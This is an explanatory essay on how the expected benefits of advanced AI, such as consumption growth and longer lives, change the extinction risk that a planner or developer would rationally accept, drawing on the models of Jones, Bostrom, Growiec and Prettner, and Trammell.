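# How the size of the expected prize changes the catastrophic risk that AI developers accept

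## What acceptable risk means and how a prize enters the calculation

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed human ability in most kinds of work, and governments have begun to treat the same goal as a matter of national power. Supporters expect very large gains, including faster economic growth, cures for disease, longer lives and, for those who build the systems early, profit and influence. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think the same systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Anyone who goes ahead therefore accepts some chance of disaster in pursuit of a prize, which here means whatever that decision-maker expects to gain if advanced AI succeeds.

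Acceptable risk, or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker still goes ahead. Economists and philosophers disagree about how it should change with the size of the prize. Suppose a developer would accept a 1% chance of killing everyone for the benefits it now expects, then learns that the benefits will be ten times as large. Should it now accept a 10% chance, something between 1% and 10%, or still only 1%?

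### The basic rule

Most attempts at an answer start from expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan, which says to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

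Take a choice with two options. Abstaining leads to a future with value V₀. Going ahead leads to catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise to a future with value V₁. If catastrophe counts as zero, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × V₁, and it beats abstaining when

(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀

Dividing by V₁ and rearranging gives the highest p that passes the test:

p* = 1 − V₀ / V₁

The risk cutoff, p*, is 50% if AI would double the value of the future, 90% if AI would increase it tenfold, and 99% if AI would increase it a hundredfold.

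These numbers depend on "ten times" referring to the gain from success over abstaining. A developer whose cutoff is 1% must think that success would make the future about 1% better than abstaining would. Multiplying that gain by ten makes the future about 10% better and raises the cutoff to about 9%. Multiplying it by ten again roughly doubles the value of the future and raises the cutoff to about 50%. The cutoff therefore rises almost in proportion to the gain at first, then more slowly as the cutoff approaches 100%.

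The same rule can be very strict when the prize is small. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with forty years left to live would be risking about 21 million minutes, so gaining five justifies a risk of roughly one in four million. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies the rule to a far bigger prize, supposing that people now have forty years left on average and that medicine developed by a superintelligent AI would raise this to 1,400. Launching the AI then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 97%. If success added only twenty years, the cutoff would be 33%.

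At the cutoff, the risk cancels out the prize, so going ahead is worth exactly as much as abstaining. The 97% figure is therefore a break-even point, not a target. V₀ is the value of the best alternative, which need not be the world as it stands today. If the economy would keep growing without advanced AI, or if a safer version could be ready in ten years, V₀ is higher and the cutoff is lower. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, so no single all-purpose number expresses a society's acceptable risk.

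### Utility, curvature and ceilings

Ten times the income makes a future less than ten times as good. Bostrom illustrates this with a coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent, since the highest risk of death they would accept for a doubling is 50%. They would take the bet if winning came with a small bonus. Few people would take it even then, because they value the years they already expect more than the extra ones.

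Extra consumption loses value in the same way. Economists describe how fast with a parameter, gamma, which measures the curvature of the line that relates utility to consumption. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard form, in which the utility of consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and includes the constant ū to make life better than death. When gamma is above 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. Economists call such utility bounded. When gamma is 1, utility is logarithmic and rises slowly but without limit.

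Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With today's consumption as the unit, today's utility is 6. The table shows how much each doubling of income adds to that, if people consume what they earn.

| Curvature (gamma) | First doubling adds | Second doubling adds | Third doubling adds | Ceiling on utility |
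|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 6.5 |

Putting these utilities into the basic rule shows where curvature matters. For a prize of doubled income, the cutoff is about 10% at gamma 1, 8% at gamma 2 and 6% at gamma 3, which is not much of a disagreement. For ten times the income it is 28%, 13% and 8%. For unlimited income it is 100%, 14% and 8%. People who would give similar answers about an ordinary economic boom can thus be worlds apart about an extraordinary one. (These figures assume that income would otherwise stay where it is. Jones's full model lets it grow without AI, and his cutoffs for the bounded cases are lower.)

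A ceiling on well-being limits the acceptable risk whatever the exact formula. If well-being could never rise more than 10% above its present level, the cutoff could never exceed 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, even for infinite wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that their cautious conclusions about AI hold unless utility is unbounded. But this kind of ceiling limits how good a year of life can be, not how many years a person can live, so Bostrom's prize of 1,360 extra years can yield a much higher cutoff than any amount of money.

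The 100% in the unbounded case could count against logarithmic utility or against expected utility theory itself. Jones finds it unappealing that any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, and he notes that much of the economics literature uses gamma above 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, risk aversion, imprecise probabilities and goods that resist comparison. At least the first three arise in decisions about AI.

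### Four meanings of a bigger prize

"The prize has grown" can describe four different changes, and they do not all push the cutoff the same way.

Larger gains from the same starting point raise V₁ and leave V₀ unchanged, so the cutoff rises. It rises very little if V₁ is already near a ceiling. At gamma 2, for example, going from ten times today's income to a hundred times raises the cutoff only from 13% to 14%.

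People may also be richer when they make the choice, which raises V₀. If incomes doubled before the decision, utility at gamma 2 would already be 6.5 out of a possible 7, and the highest cutoff that any amount of further wealth could justify would drop from 14% to 7%. Loose claims that AI will make everyone rich tend to confuse this case with the previous one. If wealth from today's systems arrives before the dangerous step, it adds to what people could lose by taking that step, while wealth that only the step can bring is part of the prize.

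Third, the developer's private reward may grow while the world's gain does not. If success would improve the average person's future by 10% and triple the value of the founders' futures, the average person's cutoff is a 9% risk of catastrophe and the founders' is 67%, even though the catastrophe would kill them all. The reward need not be money. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. Because they face more threats than humanity as a whole does, they gain more from a protective AI and will accept a higher risk to deploy it.

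Finally, the prize gap may widen, meaning the difference between what the winner of a race gets and what the loser gets. In a race, abstaining no longer preserves the status quo, because a rival may win. Suppose that winning would leave a firm exactly as well off as it is today and losing would leave it half as well off. Compared with today the firm has nothing to gain, yet if it is sure that a rival will otherwise win, its cutoff is 50%. (If the rival might itself cause the catastrophe, abstaining is worth still less.)

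Much of the disagreement about AI and risk comes from authors varying different terms. Jones shows that a higher starting value of life (V₀) lowers the cutoff, and Bostrom shows that a much longer life after success, which increases V₁, raises it. These results are compatible. The dispute is real when both terms change together, or when someone uses a private reward or a fear of losing to defend a risk that falls on everybody.

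### Risk that people should accept and risk that they do accept

To find the cutoff for society as a whole, economists ask what a planner should do, meaning an imagined decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. No such planner runs an AI company, but the decisions of those who do can be judged against what the planner would choose. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposes a different benchmark, that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. He objects to adding up gains across people because the total can be large even when some individuals lose.

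In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Aaronson put his "Faust parameter" at perhaps as high as 2%. This is the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook it for his separate estimate of the actual risk, which was also around 2%. Under the basic rule, a 2% cutoff implies that a world with those answers is only about 2% better than one without them. Either Aaronson places a modest value on the answers, or he applies a stricter standard to extinction than expected utility. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is far stricter and calls for developers to first reduce existential risk to a negligible level, for example under 0.001% per century.

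Anyone who states an acceptable risk must also specify whether it applies to each model or to all models together. Häggström points out that a developer who accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its competitors. At 2% per release, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half after 35 releases.

The risk that developers accept in practice is harder to measure, because it has to be inferred from their conduct. Companies seldom publish a probability. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. The company would therefore proceed in more circumstances than before, but the change does not show how much risk it thinks it is taking. Developers can also act against their own interest. In the model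 of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving human-level AI has a negative expected payoff for them.

One hypothesis is that a developer's risk tolerance is fixed, so it uses every gain in safety to increase speed or capability until the risk returns to its old level. Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% risk, and each step up in capability adds one percentage point. It takes five steps. If a new safety technique halves the risk per step, it takes ten, and the risk is 5% again. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety measures in groups of language models, recounts a similar proposal about whole populations, made by the psychologist Wilde in 1982. He proposed that people have a target level of risk and behave more dangerously when a safety device brings them below it. *Notes on risk compensation* reports the classic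 case, Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously.

*Notes on risk compensation* models a single AI lab that chooses how far to push capability. In the simplest version of the model, the lab fully offsets extra safety, keeping the risk exactly constant, only if it regards life without AI as no better than the catastrophe. With other preferences, extra safety can lower the risk or even raise it.

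A fixed tolerance also differs from a cutoff. If success would double the value of the future, the cutoff is 50%, but a project with a 5% risk is worth 1.9 times as much as abstaining, and cutting the risk to 1% raises that to 1.98 times. The developer therefore has good reason to keep some of the extra safety, unless going faster is worth more.

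## The case that richer societies should accept less risk

Someone with a comfortable home and plenty to eat gains little from another rise in income but would lose everything by dying. Economists have argued for caution on this basis. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls safety "a luxury," which in economics means a good that takes a larger share of people's spending as they get richer. If so, a rich society should turn down some gambles that a poor one would be right to take.

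### How wealth raises the value of life

The argument began in health economics. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Hall and Jones explained why health care takes a growing share of income in rich countries. As people consume more in a given year, further consumption soon adds little to their well-being, but additional years of life keep their value, so people spend a larger share of their income on living longer.

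Jones extended this to dangerous technology in *Life and Growth* (2016), where each new invention usually raises living standards but occasionally kills people. If utility is bounded, a society in this model eventually stops inventing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the general result a "pivot to safety", in which people accept slower growth for a better chance of survival. Jones then asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024; working paper 2023) when AI progress should continue and when it should stop.

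In these models, wealth's effect on how much risk people will accept depends on how fast the value of a year of life rises with income. At gamma 2, doubling the average American's income would raise that value from 6 years of consumption to 13. Each year's consumption would also be twice as large, so the dollar value would rise from $250,000 to about $1 million. Under logarithmic utility, the same doubling would raise the value only from 6 years of consumption to 6.7. Life becomes more valuable in both cases, but under logarithmic utility its value rises so slowly that wealth hardly changes how much risk people will accept.

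### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate g per year and kills everyone with probability δ per year. Jones treats the whole run as instantaneous, so nobody waits for the growth, and survivors keep their higher consumption forever.

After T years of running, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner therefore chooses T to maximise

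e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c), which is everything. The planner stops when the two are equal:

g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), or u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. So the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this threshold, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

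Suppose the AI delivers 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, so the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. A year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption today, so the planner switches the AI on, then switches it off once people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their yearly consumption. Jones's results show how much this stopping point depends on the curvature of the utility function.

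| Curvature (gamma) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With gamma at 2 or 3, a few years of fast growth make people value their lives too much to keep taking the risk.

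The 33% depends on the assumed yearly risk of 1% as well as on logarithmic utility. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the value of 6 that people already place on a year of life, and the planner never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". Regardless of gamma, the model implies that at today's value of life, AI that brings 10% growth is not worth running at all if the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%.

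(The percentages in the table are also not quite risk cutoffs. They are the risks that a planner chooses to run when free to stop at any time. A planner at gamma 2 who had to take or leave the same 57% gain in one gamble would accept up to 5.7%.)

At gamma 2, anyone who consumes about $63,000 a year, 57% more than the average American, has already reached the stopping point and would leave the AI off. Someone who consumes half the average would want it to run for about eleven years, at a total risk of 11%. These two results come from applying Jones's formula, but Jones himself concludes that people in poor countries, and poorer Americans, have more reason to gamble. Most people consume far less than the average American, so a planner who gave everyone equal weight would probably accept more risk than Jones's American calibration implies.

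### Why a faster AI can mean less total risk

Jones's table covers only 10% growth. The next table applies his formula to faster AI-driven growth, holding the yearly extinction risk at 1%. Only the figures in the first row appear in his paper.

| Growth while the AI runs | Total risk, gamma 1 | Total risk, gamma 2 | Total risk, gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
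| 40% | 57% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

When gamma is 2, the total risk the planner accepts rises with the AI's growth rate, peaks at about 5.4% when growth is near 17%, and then falls. Faster growth offers more for each year of danger, so the planner wants to get richer before stopping. The planner stops at 1.57 times today's consumption when growth is 10%, and at 14 times when growth is 100%. But reaching that higher level takes only 2.7 years, compared with 4.5 years at 10% growth, so the planner spends less time exposed to the risk. Under logarithmic utility, the planner's desire for further income keeps pace with the AI's growth, and the total risk keeps rising towards 63%.

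So a larger prize can lower the total risk that a planner accepts, even if starting wealth doesn't change. This assumes that faster AI is no more dangerous per year. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to growth, g/δ stays at 10, and the planner at gamma 2 stops at 1.57 times today's consumption with a total risk of 4.4%, whatever the speed. Many people who expect very fast growth from AI also expect it to be more dangerous than slower AI, so the hump gives them no reason to expect a lower total risk.

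### A single gamble

Perhaps nobody will be able to stop a powerful AI once it is running, so Jones's second model treats the launch as one gamble, with all of the extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year for good or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The cutoffs below assume that AI does not lengthen lives. Longer lives would raise them a great deal.

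| Curvature (gamma) | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The larger prize has the higher cutoff in every row, as the basic rule implies, but the increase is small when utility is bounded. At gamma 3, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by less than one percentage point.

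Starting wealth has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. For infinite consumption, Jones's cutoff is

p* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀ / r)

where v is the value of a year of life today, g₀ is growth without AI, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, including the ordinary risk of death. The first factor is the share of the highest possible utility that people still lack, which is one seventh at gamma 2. The second is the part of that gap that ordinary growth would leave open, after discounting. With growth and discounting both at 2%, it is one half. Multiplying the two gives the 7.1% in the table.

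If people were twice as rich when they decided, v would be 13 instead of 6. The first factor would fall to 1/14, and the cutoff would fall to 3.6%. If their wealth doubled again, the cutoff would be 1.8%.

Growing wealth can easily lower the acceptable risk by more than a larger prize raises it. A society at today's income should accept up to a 4.9% risk for 10% growth. If its income doubles while it deliberates, and the prize meanwhile rises to infinite consumption, it should accept only up to 3.6%.

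The argument holds even without great concern for distant generations. Giving the future more weight makes the planner stricter still, because a catastrophe eliminates that whole future, while extra consumption adds only a bounded amount of utility to each year. When Jones cuts r from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at gamma 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as r does. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, as many people think, his cutoffs are too high.

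### Why some estimates are far stricter

Growiec and Prettner compute the same kind of cutoff, for an AI that takes over economic decisions and either kills everyone immediately or sets off rapid growth. These are their results at a discount rate of 3%.

| Growth with AI | Cutoff, curvature 1 | Cutoff, curvature 1.5 | Cutoff, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
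| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Under logarithmic utility, raising the growth rate from 5% to 40% adds 44 percentage points to the cutoff. At a curvature of 1.5 it adds less than a fifth of one point. Their preferred case is 30% growth at that curvature, which gives a cutoff of 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper prints this as 0.0028%, treating the fraction 0.0028 as if it were already a percentage.)

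Jones's cutoff at the sharper curvature of 2 is several per cent, so curvature cannot explain why these numbers are so low. They are low because of the value assigned to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This figure looks like an American's yearly consumption in dollars. If so, life in their model becomes no better than death when income falls to about one dollar a year.

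Under logarithmic utility this choice is fairly harmless, because it makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from Jones's 6. At a curvature of 1.5 it makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million for Jones's average American. At a curvature of 2 the figure is about 47,000 years, which is implausible because people who valued life that highly would not accept the risk of driving to work.

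With Jones's value of 6 in their formula, the cutoffs at a curvature of 1.5 run from 6.6% for 5% growth to 17% for 40% growth, and the cutoff in the preferred case is about 16% instead of 0.28%. So their conclusion that society should avoid advanced AI unless it is almost completely safe depends on an implausibly high value of life. The weaker conclusion still holds, because even with a value of 6, no amount of growth could raise the cutoff above about 19%. But between 5% growth and that limit, the size of the prize affects the cutoff considerably more than it does in their table.

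The same correction applies to their results on delayed extinction. If an AI takeover were certain to end in extinction, their planner would agree to it in the preferred case only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With Jones's value of life, the minimum delay falls to about 63 years.

Growiec and Prettner also interpret their low-curvature results as a description of how real decision-makers might behave, separate from what a planner should choose. Those decision-makers may be a few company heads and political leaders, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The high cutoffs under logarithmic utility may be closer to the risk they would accept.

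### What a rich society should pay for safety

So far the planner could only take the risk or refuse it. But if AI is coming anyway, a society that values life more highly can spend more on making it safe. A larger prize makes a given risk more worth reducing, as well as more worth taking, because the catastrophe would destroy a better future. In Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic case with a 3% discount rate, a planner facing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would give up 71% of consumption every year to remove it if AI brought 5% growth, and 91% if AI brought 40% growth.

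Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones uses the pandemic to show that society has already made large sacrifices to avoid small risks of death, though he does not claim that the response was the right size.

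The model has a simple structure. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, and this value is the part that grows with wealth.

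Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that AI causes extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also sets gamma at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones varies the value of life to show how a richer society would differ.

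| Value of a life | Share of output to spend | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| $10 million | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |

People who value their lives more spend more to reduce risk and accept less of it, as the luxury argument predicts. The remaining risk does not fall very far, though, because half of it cannot be removed at any price and the rest gets steadily more expensive to remove.

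These enormous shares depend on how effective the spending is assumed to be, and nobody knows what fraction of AI risk money can remove. Jones therefore runs ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share averages 8.1% of output. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk is small and the spending does little. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% is not the probability that the world needs no safety spending. The simulations do show that a high value of life justifies safety spending only if the spending can reduce the risk enough.

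### Growing out of danger

If wealth makes people more careful, economic growth might itself be a route to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work this out for a society in which dangerous technology already exists. In their model the yearly risk of catastrophe is

risk = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people allow themselves, and k, α and β are constants. Technology raises the risk, and holding back consumption lowers it, whether by banning hazardous methods or by paying for protection. The model requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society could always use the gains from new technology to buy more safety without becoming poorer.

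At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth comparatively little. The planner therefore consumes everything, and the risk rises with technology. Later, people are rich enough that safety is worth more than the extra consumption. The planner then gives up a growing share of output for safety, and the risk falls even though consumption keeps growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

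Whether the accepted risk falls fast enough depends on the curvature, gamma. On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the damage from the extra risk, which depends on how much civilisation is worth. When gamma is above 1, that worth approaches a ceiling while the benefit of 1% more consumption shrinks towards zero, so the accepted risk must shrink too. At gamma 2, each doubling of consumption halves the yearly risk in the long run, just as doubling starting income halves Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and humanity has some chance of never suffering the catastrophe. When gamma is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

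In an illustrative simulation with gamma at 1.5, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten years of the dangerous period. The simulated planner sacrifices nothing for safety until the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this is unappealing, and slightly different assumptions would remove it.

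Even if richer societies should accept less risk, it doesn't follow that they should slow growth. In Jones's models, stopping growth is perfectly safe, so a cautious planner stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to the assumption that stopping is safe in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. If any risky technology already exists, standing still leaves people exposed to it indefinitely, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

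How far this applies to AI depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from living with a technology, reaching a richer and safer state quickly helps. If it comes from developing the technology, as in Jones's gamble, the 2024 version finds that faster progress may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Its favourable results also assume a planner who regulates well. Growth makes people willing to pay for safety, but if institutions fail to act on that willingness, faster growth can bring the dangers sooner without the protection.

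When the planner expects faster growth later, it accepts less risk now, even before anyone is richer, because there is more to lose. This holds only for growth that does not depend on taking the gamble.

### Whether well-being has a ceiling

The whole case depends on curvature above 1, which implies a ceiling on the utility that income can provide. Economists inferred this ceiling by choosing a convenient formula, estimating its curvature from choices among ordinary incomes, and extending the curve to incomes that nobody has ever had.

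Trammell, who helped build the theory, makes the sharpest version of this complaint in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk he describes as preliminary. He imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each additional horse adds less to well-being, and would conclude that well-being has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class person today, with antibiotics and a telephone, seems better off than anyone could be with an infinite supply of horses and nothing else. The limit the economists found was real, but it applied only to the well-being that horses could provide.

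Trammell's alternative gives each kind of good its own bounded curve for well-being and adds the curves together, so every new kind of good raises the maximum possible well-being. A larger loaf of bread is not a new kind of good, because people could already buy two small ones. Trammell finds it very plausible that people today are close to the maximum for existing goods, but even then, well-being can grow without limit as long as new kinds of goods keep arriving.

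The basic rule's 14% cutoff for unlimited income at gamma 2 covers only the goods that exist now. If AI also doubled the range of distinct goods, Trammell's formula would double the ceiling, and the cutoff would rise to 57%. Neither Jones nor Trammell makes this calculation. The 57% figure assumes that the new goods would never arrive without AI, which is the most favourable assumption for the gamble. If ordinary research would produce the same goods a few decades later, much of the increase in the cutoff disappears.

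New goods also weaken the link between wealth and caution. *Growth models and new goods* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of Trammell's paper, which finds that standard models overstate how much growth will shift people from consumption towards other goods. Safety is one of those other goods. In Trammell's formula, if the range of goods grows as fast as consumption, a year of life stays worth six years of consumption no matter how rich people become, and safety is no longer a luxury.

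The prize also becomes harder to measure. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, expresses it as a rate of consumption growth, but official statistics may capture new kinds of goods badly. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, questions whether real GDP can measure prosperity at all. As Anson Ho summarizes the paper, technology could accelerate by many orders of magnitude while measured growth barely changed. The data could then make an enormous prize look modest, or the reverse.

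The strength of this objection depends on how quickly AI would create things that no quantity of present goods could replace. The objection does not show that well-being is unbounded or support a gamma of 1 for existing goods. Trammell suggests estimating how quickly new kinds of goods appeared in the past from the gap between people's strong dislike of risk and their relative willingness to save for a richer future. If the range of goods grew half as fast as consumption, doubling consumption at gamma 2 would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to about 9 years of consumption, instead of to 13. People would still grow more careful as they grew richer, but only about 40% as much as in Jones's model.

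## The case that larger gains justify larger risks

Extra money soon loses value because it only improves years that people would have lived anyway. An AI that cured cancer and heart disease would lengthen lives, and Jones treats longer lives as the main exception to his cautious results. If AI halves mortality as well as speeding up growth, the planner in his model accepts roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction, even when consumption can raise utility only up to a low limit.

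### What longer lives do to the cutoff

In Jones's single gamble, 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful AI lowers the death rate to 0.5% and so doubles life expectancy to 200.

| Curvature (gamma) | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for 10% growth and halved mortality | Cutoff for infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
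| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion (gamma) of 3, halving mortality raises the highest acceptable catastrophic risk by almost 25 percentage points. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption then raises it by less than half a point.

Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If people die of ordinary causes at a rate m and AI causes extinction at a rate δ, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that adds half a percentage point to yearly extinction risk and removes half a percentage point from yearly deaths from disease does not change anyone's chance of survival, and any economic growth is an additional benefit. The planner can compare years of life with death directly, but must first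 convert consumption using a bounded utility function.

The size of the effect follows from the discount rate r, which includes ordinary mortality. Without AI, r is 2%, so constant well-being that lasts indefinitely is worth 1/r, or 50, undiscounted years of it. Halving mortality lowers r to 1.5% and raises that value to 67 years. Under the basic rule, this gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Everything above 25% in the table comes from consumption. Even if AI eliminated ordinary death, longer lives alone would justify a risk of only 50%, because the planner would still discount the future at 1% a year.

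### Why concern for the future can raise the cutoff

Jones finds that a planner who gives the future more weight accepts less risk when AI only raises consumption, but more when AI also lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the highest risk the planner accepts from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction raises that cutoff from 30% to 91%. With a gamma of 3 and the same halving of mortality, the cutoff after the reduction is also 91%.

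This is because every later generation gets the longer lives too. In this version, AI lowers r from 0.55% to 0.05%. That raises the value of the future elevenfold, from about 182 years of well-being to 2,000, which is enough to justify a very large gamble.

Part of that gain comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He therefore adds a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. With no discounting, a utilitarian would still accept a risk as high as 50% in this example, though that is well below the earlier 91%.

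Both examples also assume that people would never get the longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality anyway, fifty years later, the 91% cutoff in Jones's formula, with consumption left out, falls to about 22%, and the 25% cutoff under his original discounting falls to about 16%. The high cutoff depends heavily on AI being the only route to longer lives, because someone who cares a great deal about the distant future should mind a fifty-year wait much less than permanent extinction.

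### Russian roulette or surgery

Bostrom's argument centres on longer life. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must choose whether to have bypass surgery, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and these risks add up to certain death. The operation may kill the patient at once, but success brings many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

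His go/no-go model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The estimate that people have forty years left without AI comes from subtracting the median age, just over 30, from global life expectancy, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years with AI is the life expectancy people would have if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. If the quality of life stays the same, the formula gives a highest acceptable risk of 97% for 1,400 years and 33% for twenty extra years. If life also becomes twice as good, the 33% rises to 67%.

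Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. He acknowledges that his 2003 work took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

### Whether extra centuries keep their value

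Bostrom then changes the model's assumptions to make the gamble less attractive. For most of these versions he reports how long to wait, not the highest risk to accept, but his formulas also give the risk below which launching now is better than never launching. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that discounting replaces the equal weighting of years.

| Assumption | Cutoff |
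|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 72% |
| Extra life is worth less the more of it a person has | 61% |

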